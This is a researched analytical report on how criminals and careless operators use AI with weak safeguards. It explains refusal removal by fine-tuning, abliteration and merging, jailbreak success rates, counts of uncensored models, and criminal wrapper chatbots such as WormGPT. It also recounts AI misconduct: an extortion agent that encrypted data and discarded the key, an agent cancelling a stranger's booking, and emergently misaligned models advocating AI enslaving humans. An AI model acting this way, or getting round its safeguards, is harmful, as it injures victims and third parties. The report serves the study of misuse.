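# AI systems with weak safeguards in the hands of criminals and careless companies: motives, misuse and errors

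## What does the claim say?

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an extortion that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, issuing commands and reading the results) ran from start to finish. The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records on a victim's server and left a demand for payment. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent displayed the only key once and never stored it, so the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying.

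Most companies that build AI systems try to make them refuse harmful requests. But the company that builds a system is often not its operator, the person or organisation that runs it and decides what to use it for. A criminal operator wants the refusals gone because they get in the way of the crime, and a careless company may not mind whether they work. The claim is that these operators' systems do harm at scale in two ways. They carry out requests that harm other people, and they make mistakes, as all AI systems do, that the operator has little reason to fix.

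### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters, or weights (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections), whenever it makes a mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Post-training then makes it useful. This stage needs less computing but a lot of human labour. Trainers show the model good answers, reward the outputs that people approve of and penalise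 the rest.

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The model is rewarded for declining them and penalised for helping, and over many rounds it comes to decline them usually. This mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) distinguishes a model's capability (what it could help with) from its disposition (what it will help with). A model that can reason like a trained chemist understands explosives whether or not it will discuss them. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, tested 27 models with requests for help with terrorism, including two whose safety training outsiders had removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A model can therefore keep its capabilities, which are expensive to build, after losing its much cheaper safety training, and much of the argument depends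 on this.

Besides safety training, a system can have safeguards outside the model: filters that block harmful requests or answers, monitoring that spots suspicious customers, and account checks that keep some people out. How many of these an operator faces depends on how they get access to the model. A company that runs its model on its own computers and takes customers' requests over the internet can use all of them, and can also ban a user or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, cannot monitor or recall the copies once it is released. Good safety training does little to change this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards however well it resists clever prompts.

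An uncensored model is one that rarely refuses, either because somebody removed its safety training or because it never had any. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse, without changing the model itself. It may fail on the next request, and the company may patch the weakness or catch the user through monitoring. Even so, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. Criminals can therefore misuse company services as well as downloaded models.

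Agents make all of these risks more serious. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, a person still has to act on it. An agent has tools (a web browser, a command line, a memory) and software that feeds each result back to the model so that it can choose the next step. It may delete a file before anyone reads its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as riskier partly because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

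### Two senses of "aligned"

People who write about AI use "aligned" in two senses, often without noticing. It can mean that a system does what its operator wants, or that the system does not harm people, whoever is giving the orders. Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, uses the second sense when it describes alignment as training that keeps a model's output consistent with human values and ethics.

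For an honest operator, there is mostly no difference between a system that follows instructions competently and one that also objects to harmful purposes. A criminal wants a system that follows instructions competently without objecting to their purpose, and sees a model's refusal to write a fraudulent email as a malfunction.

They can also diverge when nobody has bad intentions. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes an agent that booked gym classes. Its user asked it to move them up a waitlist, and the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation to do it. The user had not asked for that, but presumably wanted the place. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests would have done little here, since the request was ordinary and the harm lay in the method.

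A system can also be aligned in neither sense. The extortion agent may be an example, since it harmed its victim and also discarded the key its operator was trying to sell. The operator may not have minded, because a victim can't tell that the key is gone until after paying, so losing it costs an extortionist nothing the first time. Removing whatever makes a system refuse to harm others does not make it good at following orders.

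### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Capable AI systems with weak safeguards are available.
2. Some operators gain from running them.
3. These systems make mistakes, and some of the mistakes hurt other people.
4. Such operators do not check for the mistakes or repair them.
5. The volume of output is large.

Therefore these systems cause harm at scale, both when they work and when they fail.

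Intended harm, the harm an operator wanted, needs only premises 1, 2 and 5. Error harm, which comes from a mistake that the operator did not want, needs all five, and a little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Let *N* be the number of tasks the systems carry out, *p* the share of tasks with an error that could hurt an outsider, *c* the share of those errors that the operator catches in time, and *h* the average damage from one that gets through. Then

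expected error harm = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *h*

In a hypothetical example, an AI system performs a million tasks and makes a dangerous error in one of every thousand. An operator who checks nothing causes 1,000 harmful incidents, while one who catches nine in ten errors causes 100. Premise 3 is about *p*, premise 4 about *c* and premise 5 about *N*. If any of these premises is badly wrong, the conclusion about errors weakens accordingly.

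The argument has a gap even if all five premises hold. A model with excellent safety training could lose a key in the same way while doing legitimate work on someone's backups, so the lost key was not a failure of refusal. Weak safeguards matter here because they let the job start. The harm attributable to them is therefore the difference between what happened and what the same operator would have done if the safeguards had been strong, whether that was doing the job by hand, using a jailbreak, or not doing it at all. This difference is much harder to measure than the number of incidents.

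**Premise 1** has the best evidence of the five, at least for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely interfered with the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but testers got past its refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the nonprofit SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, while the closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking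 test on it. CAISI (2026) rated GLM-5.2's overall capabilities as similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

By August 2026 Z.ai had a successor to its GLM-5.2 model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of exploiting such flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners and then published them.

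Two findings would count against premise 1. The first is that open-weight models pass tests but fail against real networks, which remains possible. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI attack a simulated corporate network. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model's safeguards did not block the attempts. The second finding would be that safety training can survive tampering. Hadley knows of no open-weight developer that has convincingly demonstrated this in public.

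Evidence for **premise 2** would be operators who earn more with a weakly safeguarded system than they could with a safeguarded one, after paying for it. Use alone does not show this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that criminal groups use general-purpose AI, and AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) relates that underground markets sell ready-made AI tools for attacks, but such tools can sell even if they don't work. When Cisco Talos tried to access one advertised criminal model, the seller supplied a login that failed and then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a way around the login page. Talos also found many criminals jailbreaking ordinary models instead, because good uncensored models need costly hardware and the sellers are so often frauds. The premise is weaker if criminals mostly ask for work that any model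 will do, such as translation or routine code. For companies, the equivalent evidence would be customers or savings won by loosening the safeguards.

Few people would dispute **premise 3** as stated. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading advice, and the known remedies do not reduce the failure rate enough for many high-stakes uses. The argument needs narrower evidence about how often AI systems make errors in the tasks these operators actually run, and about who is harmed. Many errors would harm only the operator. For example, malicious software that crashes on launch spares its intended victims. It would also help to know how often criminals make the same mistakes when they write their tools by hand. If they make them just as often, the AI has added nothing except perhaps speed.

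**Premise 4** is the weakest, and is probably false as a statement about all such operators. On 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after the first report on the extortion agent, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described the same operator's return with purpose-built software that does preserve a way to recover the key. It is not known whether the lost key prompted the change, and the new software was also better in several other respects. But an operator who invests in better tools does repair some things. It would be more defensible to say that operators repair errors that lose them money but leave those that hurt only other people. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same operators over time and see which errors persist. Operators may even have a motive not to check what their agents do. A commenter on *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective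 Altruism Forum, has a hunch, not backed by data, that someone who gives an agent a vague order to make money and lets it find an illegal way gains some deniability.

On **premise 5**, these systems are cheap to run. For short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for the closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices. Low prices make a large volume possible but don't show that it exists. Establishing that would require counts of messages sent, systems attacked and people defrauded, and an estimate of how many there would have been without AI. If AI-written fraud has mostly replaced fraud that people used to write themselves, *N* is large and the added harm is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the prevalence of emerging risks among the things researchers still lack the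 evidence to measure.

### Three kinds of harm

The categories of intended harm and harm caused by error leave out a case that matters for companies. A company may not want anyone to get hurt but know that some people will, and carry on because stopping would cost it money. The first two examples below are invented.

| Kind of harm | The operator's attitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | Wants it | A criminal has a model write an email that tricks someone into giving up a bank password |
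| Harm a company tolerates for profit | Foresees it and accepts it | A chatbot company leaves its filters weak because refusals drive customers away, and some customers use the service to harass people |
| Error harm | Does not want it | The extortion agent loses the only key to its victim's data |

One incident can fall into more than one row. The extortionist wanted the records encrypted, but their permanent loss was, as far as anyone can tell, a mistake. A harm can also change rows over time. If the gym agent's developer learned that it cancels strangers' bookings and left it that way because users liked getting the freed places, the next cancelled booking would belong in the middle row.

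## How is safety training removed, and what else does removal change?

An operator who wants an uncensored model can remove the refusals from an open-weight model or download a copy that somebody else has altered. The easier this is, the more weakly safeguarded systems there can be. Removing refusals may also affect how often these systems go wrong. If it damages the rest of the model, uncensored systems will make more mistakes than ordinary ones, and errors will cause more harm even if criminals attempt nothing new.

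### Where uncensored models come from

The simplest kind of model with weak safeguards is a base model, which never had any safety training to remove. It will continue almost any text a user types, and developers publish many base models for other people to build on.

Safety training uses examples to teach a model to refuse, and further training with new examples can undo it. Some people delete every refusal and ethical caveat from an ordinary collection of conversations, then train the model on what remains. Others train it on harmful material, such as hate speech or malicious code, which also teaches it to produce more. Both approaches cost far less than the original training because only a small part of the model needs adjusting. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports that one team removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200.

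Safety training can also be removed without further training, by a method called abliteration that dates from 2024. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises the finding behind it, which comes from Arditi and colleagues. As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues compared the average point for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones in 13 chat models. The difference between the two averages is a direction in that space. Shifting a model's activations in that direction made the model refuse, and removing the part of the activations that lay along it suppressed refusals. Anyone who has the weights can edit them to make this removal permanent.

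Removing the refusal direction is roughly like cancelling the northward part of a ship's motion as it sails north-east. The ship still moves east as fast as before. In this picture, the model's knowledge of chemistry lies along other directions and survives the edit. The picture is somewhat simplified, because the estimated refusal direction also contains some of what harmless requests have in common, so cancelling it can disturb ordinary answers. Researchers also disagree about whether refusal takes up one direction or several.

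People can also merge two or more models into one by combining their parameters. If one of them is uncensored, the merged model's compliance with harmful requests tends to fall between that of the original models. In one example from *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), the two original models answered 85% and 47% of harmful requests, and the merged model answered 58%.

The same study compared uncensored models with the models they came from. The researchers sampled 12 models for each method and gave each one 55 harmful requests on subjects from malware to child abuse. The table includes compression, which stores a model's parameters less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, because many uncensored models are compressed copies.

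| How the model was made | Harmful requests answered by the model it came from | Harmful requests answered by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Suppressing refusals | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Only the first two methods turn a model that usually refuses into one that usually complies. Merging and compression mostly started with models that were already uncensored.

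These figures are rough because each method was tested on only 12 models, and the way refusals were counted probably understates the change. Lin and colleagues searched each answer for 227 stock refusal phrases, so an answer that opens with a warning and then helps anyway can count as a refusal. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) found that a phrase search of this type counted 72.2% of requests as answered, while a trained classifier counted 95.7%. But an answer isn't necessarily useful to a criminal. In Young's 2026 tests, an automatic judge rated only about three quarters of the non-refusals as harmful.

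Sokhansanj got a similar result with other models and other requests. Twenty modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of 50 unsafe requests, while five unmodified ones averaged 19.2%. Size made little difference. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as readily as ones with 70 billion.

Newer models are not always better than older ones at resisting the removal of refusals. Young tested five pairs of models, each an older release and a newer one, by removing refusals from both and counting how many of 972 harmful requests they still declined. With methods that cancel a direction, the newer model's remaining refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than the older one's in one pair and no higher in another. These figures also understate how much refusal other people can remove. Of eight altered models that members of the public had already posted online, four refused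 less than the best version Young made from the same original. One of them refused only 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best version.

### How many there are, and what people do with them

Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, hosted over 700,000 models by June 2024. Installing one takes at least ten minutes, so testing them all on a single machine would take more than 13 years. Lin and colleagues instead relied on family relationships between models.

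The researchers built a graph in which every point is a model or a training dataset and every arrow records descent, such as a model being a compressed copy of another or having been trained on a particular dataset. Each point also carries a numerical summary of its published description. The researchers labelled 1,218 models as uncensored, 1,218 as censored, and 171 datasets by type. They then trained a neural network to classify each point from its own description and those of its neighbours, and to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Ancestry can reveal that a model is uncensored even if its page never mentions safeguards, for example if its maker trained an uncensored model further on toxic data. The network correctly classified 98.9% of the labelled models it had not seen, compared with 74.2% for a simple keyword search. However, the labels came from descriptions rather than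 tests, so the 98.9% measures how well the network reproduces what makers write about their models.

As of July 2025, the method had classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. The researchers had found most of the 17,104 by searching for words like "uncensored" and "lewd", so the result doesn't show that two thirds of all models are uncensored.

They also checked how 106 models behave, counting both the 48 they sampled and the models these came from. They classed 84 as uncensored and 22 as censored. They report that all 84 were "indeed uncensored", but 36 of those were apparently parent models outside the random sample, and the 84 answered only 69.3% of the harmful requests on average. The censored models answered 23.1%. The uncensored models answered requests for help with malware most often (89%) and requests for adult content least often (40%), which is odd because most people seem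 to want them for adult content.

About three quarters of the 11,598 models (8,647) are compressed copies, and one uncensored model can have several. Without the copies, about 2,950 models remain. The copies matter because compression lets a model run on an ordinary home computer, but they don't add to the variety of models available.

The download figures need even more care. The models average 15,461 downloads each, or roughly 179 million in total. The most downloaded, with almost 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral. It fits the researchers' definition because it has no safeguards, but nobody removed any, and people build many harmless things on it. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are general-purpose ones that Mistral and the research group EleutherAI published themselves. Those seven account for about 73 million downloads, or two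 fifths of the total.

Sokhansanj's count is closer to what most people would call uncensored models, because it covers models whose labels suggest tampering or include "roleplay". In September 2025 the count stood at 8,608 models, with 43.1 million downloads in total. A single mainstream model had 38.4 million. Download totals also don't measure how many people use a model. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer every day may download it every day, while a website can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

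Still, the supply of uncensored models is growing. According to Lin and colleagues, the number of new ones rose from 42 a month in April 2023 to 872 a month in March 2025. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with suppressed refusals by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing the refusals used to take a senior data scientist, but the head of one AI security company told the broadcaster that anybody with a $400 laptop can now do it.

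How people use these models is harder to establish. Going by the makers' descriptions, 3,446 of the 11,598 are for sexual role-play and 413, under 4%, are for offensive hacking. Lin and colleagues also looked for applications, starting with 853 websites that advertised uncensored AI. They narrowed these to 188 that seemed to offer it for text, and identified the underlying models in 65. Of those, 52 used at least one uncensored model. Thirty-seven offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 sexual stories, with some offering more than one. The study classes the sexual services as "malicious", which is too broad a label where adults are writing fiction. But it also found that 78% of the role-play sites had characters that people could use to act out child sexual abuse.

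These services bring in some money, though the study can't show how much. About 71% of the 52 sites charged through subscriptions or credits. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users, and the researchers found 183 accounts on its discussion channel that mentioned paying, which they treat as the minimum number of paying users.

There is much less direct evidence of criminal interest. Among 16,106 listings on three underground forums, the researchers found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12 experienced users explained how to set up one's own model. Criminals who use these models quietly would not appear in a count of listings, so 32 is a poor guide to the total. Still, 32 forum listings is far fewer than the 11,598 models on a website, and the researchers did not count victims.

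Some users have good reasons for wanting refusals removed. Michigan Public mentions security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Clerks at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use AI to draft translations and summaries of criminal rulings. Many of these rulings describe rape or child abuse, and models sometimes add a content warning or refuse to process them.

### Does removal make a model err more?

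In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried to help a court whose work AI models sometimes refused. They suppressed refusals in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, and its refusal rate on the court's type of work fell from 6.8% to zero. The translations were almost as good as before, and the summaries seem to have improved, because the original model had sometimes left out details of the offence.

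On standard tests afterwards, the model's general knowledge score fell from 81.3 to 80.6, and its score for following instructions rose by half a point. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 71.5 to 64.4. If the score is read as the percentage of questions answered correctly, the model made a quarter more errors. The success rate for requests that really were harmful rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. So even a lawful user with a narrow purpose ended up with a model that was much more likely to help a criminal and somewhat less truthful.

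That result covers only one model and one ability, truthfulness. Young measured five abilities, including reasoning and writing code, in 42 altered models. The average change ranged from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 0.9, and many of the smaller differences are within the noise of the tests. A further variant of the method seriously damaged one model, which lost 21.4 points on average and 53 on one coding test. A criminal who wanted a programming assistant would presumably notice such a loss and choose another model.

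Smaller losses of ability are easier to miss. Software that automates removal tries to limit the damage by measuring how far the first word of the model's replies to harmless requests has shifted. Young found no correlation between this measurement and the loss of ability, so someone who relies on it can publish a worse model without knowing.

Removing safety training seems especially likely to damage a model's mathematical ability. In Young's 2025 study of three small, older models, scores for general knowledge and common sense fell by less than two points. On school mathematics, however, one model's score fell from 70.9% to 52.1% with one removal tool and rose to 72.4% with another. The damage therefore depends on the tool as well as the model.

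Young's explanation is that a small disturbance early in a calculation carries through to the answer. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent, which also works in steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then succeeds in 0.99²⁰ of its attempts, or 82%. If removing safety training cut reliability per step to 98%, the success rate would fall to 67%. These numbers are invented, and the tests above mostly involve single questions, but the example shows why a one-point drop might matter more to an extortionist using an agent than to somebody chatting with a model.

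Accuracy tests can miss changes in judgement. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their uncensored versions predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall, week by week for 18 weeks. The original models never refused this task, but the uncensored versions still predicted a rise more often from the same evidence, by 12.2 percentage points in one model and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words expressing doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. None of the versions showed any skill at picking shares.

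The study is a draft by an independent researcher, the market mostly rose during those weeks, and the same person had altered both models, so it is weak evidence that uncensored models are optimistic in general. But it gives some reason to think that removing safety training can change decisions unrelated to refusing. An agent that is slightly too optimistic might, for instance, assume that a backup had worked, though the study did not test this.

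Fafuła also found two sources of error unrelated to refusals. One uncensored model came with an outdated formatting file, which garbled the instructions before they reached the model, and Fafuła had to discard the whole run. In an earlier pilot, heavily compressed models gave conflicting answers in 45% of cases when asked the same question five times, compared with 5 to 9% for the full-precision versions. Fafuła attributes this largely to the compression and to a more complicated prompt. Three quarters of the models in the count by Lin and colleagues are compressed, so an operator who downloads one from a stranger may get more errors from compression or a faulty formatting file than from the missing safety training.

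Removing safety training can also increase mistakes because a model that no longer refuses takes on tasks it would otherwise have declined, including ones it is bad at. Young cites an experiment in which suppressing refusals raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose only from 46% to 50%. In such a case, the error rate per task may barely change, but the model fails more often in total because it attempts more tasks.

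These changes don't make an altered model less reliable than a criminal's alternatives. Young also cites a study in which researchers trained models to refuse harmless topics, so that they could mark the answers, and then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. By that standard, a well-made uncensored model is more dependable than a jailbroken one.

### Emergent misalignment

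Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can also make it behave badly in unrelated matters, an effect that Betley and colleagues named emergent misalignment. In 2025 they trained models to write code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards the models also gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The effect did not appear when the training examples contained the same code but showed users asking for it for a class on computer security.

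*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. A model that has only lost its refusals will help a user who asks for something harmful, while a model with emergent misalignment may harm a user who asked for something innocent. Losing refusals therefore makes intended harm easier, while emergent misalignment adds to error harm, because even criminal users don't want an assistant that works against them.

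Studies disagree about how often this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and notes that even a very small adjustment to a model can produce it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, though larger models generally showed more misalignment. In most cases, the models learned the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping the training early prevented both the misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task.

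Other follow-ups suggest that the effect is real but uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the same training makes a model much worse on some questions than on others, and that the model's activations before training partly predict which ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of that apparent reversal disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. According to research cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the measured rate also changes substantially with the choice of judge and threshold. The usual measure can't distinguish a malicious model from one that has become less capable. Why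 narrow training affects behavior more broadly is still an open question.

For most uncensored models the risk is probably small. Neither suppressing a direction nor deleting refusals from a dataset adds harmful examples from which a model could learn to behave badly. The most exposed models are those trained on toxic material, and Lin and colleagues could identify only 454 of these among their 11,598, though merged and compressed descendants would add to the number. The risk is also lower for smaller models, if *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is right, and the most common uncensored model in Sokhansanj's count has about 8 billion parameters.

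That could change as more people retrain very large open-weight models. The remedy is to test a model repeatedly during training and stop before it develops harmful behavior. This takes little extra work for a laboratory that already runs such tests, but someone trying to remove the refusals will probably test for refusals and little else. If the model has also learned to insert security holes into code, the criminal using it may be the first to encounter them.

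## What do criminal AI services sell?

Criminals who don't want to run an uncensored model themselves can pay for a criminal chatbot. Sellers advertise these on underground forums and the messaging app Telegram, often under names ending in "GPT". Many sellers say they built their own model, but hardly any seem to have done so. Most of the services that researchers have managed to look inside were wrapper services, which pass customers' requests to someone else's model. The seller typically adds a jailbreak to each request, so the customer is paying for a way round the model's safety training.

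### The market in 2023

Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic study of this trade, *Malla*. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for terms related to language models, and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023. Only 25 of these, fewer than one in 500, advertised criminal AI services, 14 services in all. The first of the 25 appeared in April 2023, and the number rose from two to 12 during July and August.

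The researchers also found 198 free chatbots that members of the public had built on two ordinary websites for sharing AI applications. They used a text classifier to pick out chatbots with suspicious descriptions, then counted those that gave at least one usable answer in three attempts at a request for malicious code, a phishing email (one that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) or a fraudulent web page. Of these, 184 could write malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails and 31 could make fraudulent web pages.

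The team obtained nine of the 14 paid services and identified the model behind seven of them. Two came with source code that showed the model, and the hosting page or network traffic revealed it for two more. For the remaining three, the researchers trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models and used it to find which model each service's answers most resembled. The classifier was about 87% accurate, but it could only return one of those six models. Its results matched what the services themselves disclosed.

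Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI models. Three used GPT-3.5, and the other three used the older Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. The source code of two Davinci-based services contained no jailbreak, because the sellers had found a model that would answer without one. The seventh service used an uncensored version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 that another company had published. Lin and colleagues therefore found no seller that had removed a model's safety training. The free chatbots were similar, with 180 running on OpenAI's models, 16 on Anthropic's, and two on an uncensored open-weight model.

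Relying on a supplier made the services fragile. OpenAI retired both Davinci models on 4 January 2024, and all three services built on them stopped working. By March, only four of the nine services were still running.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model behind it | Code answers that compiled | Phishing emails that were readable and passed a spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% | 25% |
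| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 65% | 13% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 27% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 67% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts, model not named | 29% | 0% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 0% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored Llama 2 | 21% | 13% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Jailbreak prompts, model not named | 11% | 0% |
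| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% |

Buyers could not judge quality by price. BadGPT had the highest subscription price of the nine and did badly at everything, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and was among the better ones. Across all 14 services, the most expensive subscription cost $199 a month. That was cheap for the trade, where one conventional worm (a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer) sold for $399.

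Some customers also paid for what they could have gotten for free. In one comparison, XXXGPT produced the same code as GPT-3.5 with a freely available jailbreak, except for the comments.

### What the buyers got

Lin and colleagues tested the quality of each service with 31 requests taken from the sellers' own advertisements, making each request three times. The share of code answers that compiled ranged from 5% to 67%. Compiling shows only that code is a valid program, so two security professionals also read 30 samples that had compiled and got past virus scanners, half from the paid services and half from the free chatbots. They judged 26 of the samples to be malicious, for instance because they deleted files or stole browser data.

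The services did much worse when asked to attack a particular target. The researchers requested programs to exploit two known security flaws in call-centre software, and installed a copy to test them on. Of the 50 exploits the services wrote, 22 compiled and none worked. Five of those 22 contained an attack of the right type. Most of the others printed a description of the flaw or downloaded a public web page about it. The team then tried the 22 programs that compiled, and 17 more written for a third flaw, on training software that is deliberately easy to break into, and seven of the 39 succeeded. A beginner could perhaps have learned something from them, but could not have used them to break into a real company.

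The services also did poorly at phishing. The researchers recruited 83 people online and showed each of them nine emails and nine web pages. Some came from the criminal services, some were fraudulent ones made by people before GPT-3.5 existed, and some were genuine. Participants caught the services' phishing emails in 78% of judgements, compared with 69% for the older human-written ones. For web pages the figures were 73% and 58%. One likely reason is that about three quarters of the services' emails contained urgent demands for personal details or money, while most of the human-written ones were meant to start a conversation or get the reader to open an attachment.

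These people were on their guard and also flagged more than a third of the genuine emails. The test left out sender addresses and links, which often reveal a fraud. Comparing the two types of phishing is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

The researchers also compared the services' output with 71 reported phishing emails and 36,343 phishing web pages, and found no close match. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a language model rarely writes the same email twice.

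Other researchers can check much of this, since the team published its requests and the services' answers. But the results are now out of date, because a wrapper service is about as capable as the model behind it, and the models of 2023 were far weaker than today's.

### WormGPT and the missing goods

WormGPT is the best-known service in the 2023 study, but the researchers never managed to test it. According to Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, its creator launched it on an underground forum in June 2023. Subscriptions cost roughly €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation about €5,000. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. GPT-J is a base model, so it had no safety training to remove. The creator said he had trained it further on malicious material, and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, repeated that claim. On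 8 August 2023 a journalist published the creator's name, and WormGPT closed the same day.

Lin and colleagues estimated that WormGPT earned $28,325, based on 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses it used between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This estimate may be too high. The coins they list, 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, would have been worth only about $11,000 at that summer's prices. The last payment also arrived five weeks after WormGPT had supposedly closed, so an imitator may have collected some of the money.

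The researchers paid for ten services but never received access to three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. WormGPT's website had promised to email access automatically after payment. Another seller, who offered a service called DarkBERT, became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked and refused to deal with them.

FraudGPT's buyers seem to have done particularly badly. Its seller gave Cisco Talos a login that didn't work, and Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* mentions several other people the seller had cheated. Yet *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, a survey by another security company, Rapid7, calls FraudGPT "a staple of the underground economy". Both could be true if later sellers took over the name and supplied a working product. But Rapid7 published no samples that would show whether the product worked, and people can talk about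 a product for years even if it never did. Revenue figures don't show this either, because a payment looks the same on the blockchain whether or not the buyer received anything.

### The services of 2025 and 2026

After WormGPT closed, other sellers adopted its name. Security companies have examined several of these successors and some rivals, and the table shows their conclusions.

| Service | Price | Model behind it | Did the seller remove safety training? |
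|---|---|---|---|
| "WormGPT" advertised in October 2024 | Subscription or single payment | Mixtral, from Mistral | Possibly, but nobody has shown it |
| "WormGPT" advertised in February 2025 | Not reported | Grok, from xAI | No sign of it |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month | Gemini, from Google | Perhaps partly |
| KawaiiGPT | Free | DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi K2 | No sign of it |
| WormGPT 4 | $50 a month or $220 for life | Not established | Not established |
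| Kriminal | $12.99 to $99 a month | Mainly Grok | No sign of it |
| Luciferus | $35 to $75 a month | Possibly Qwen, from Alibaba | Not established |

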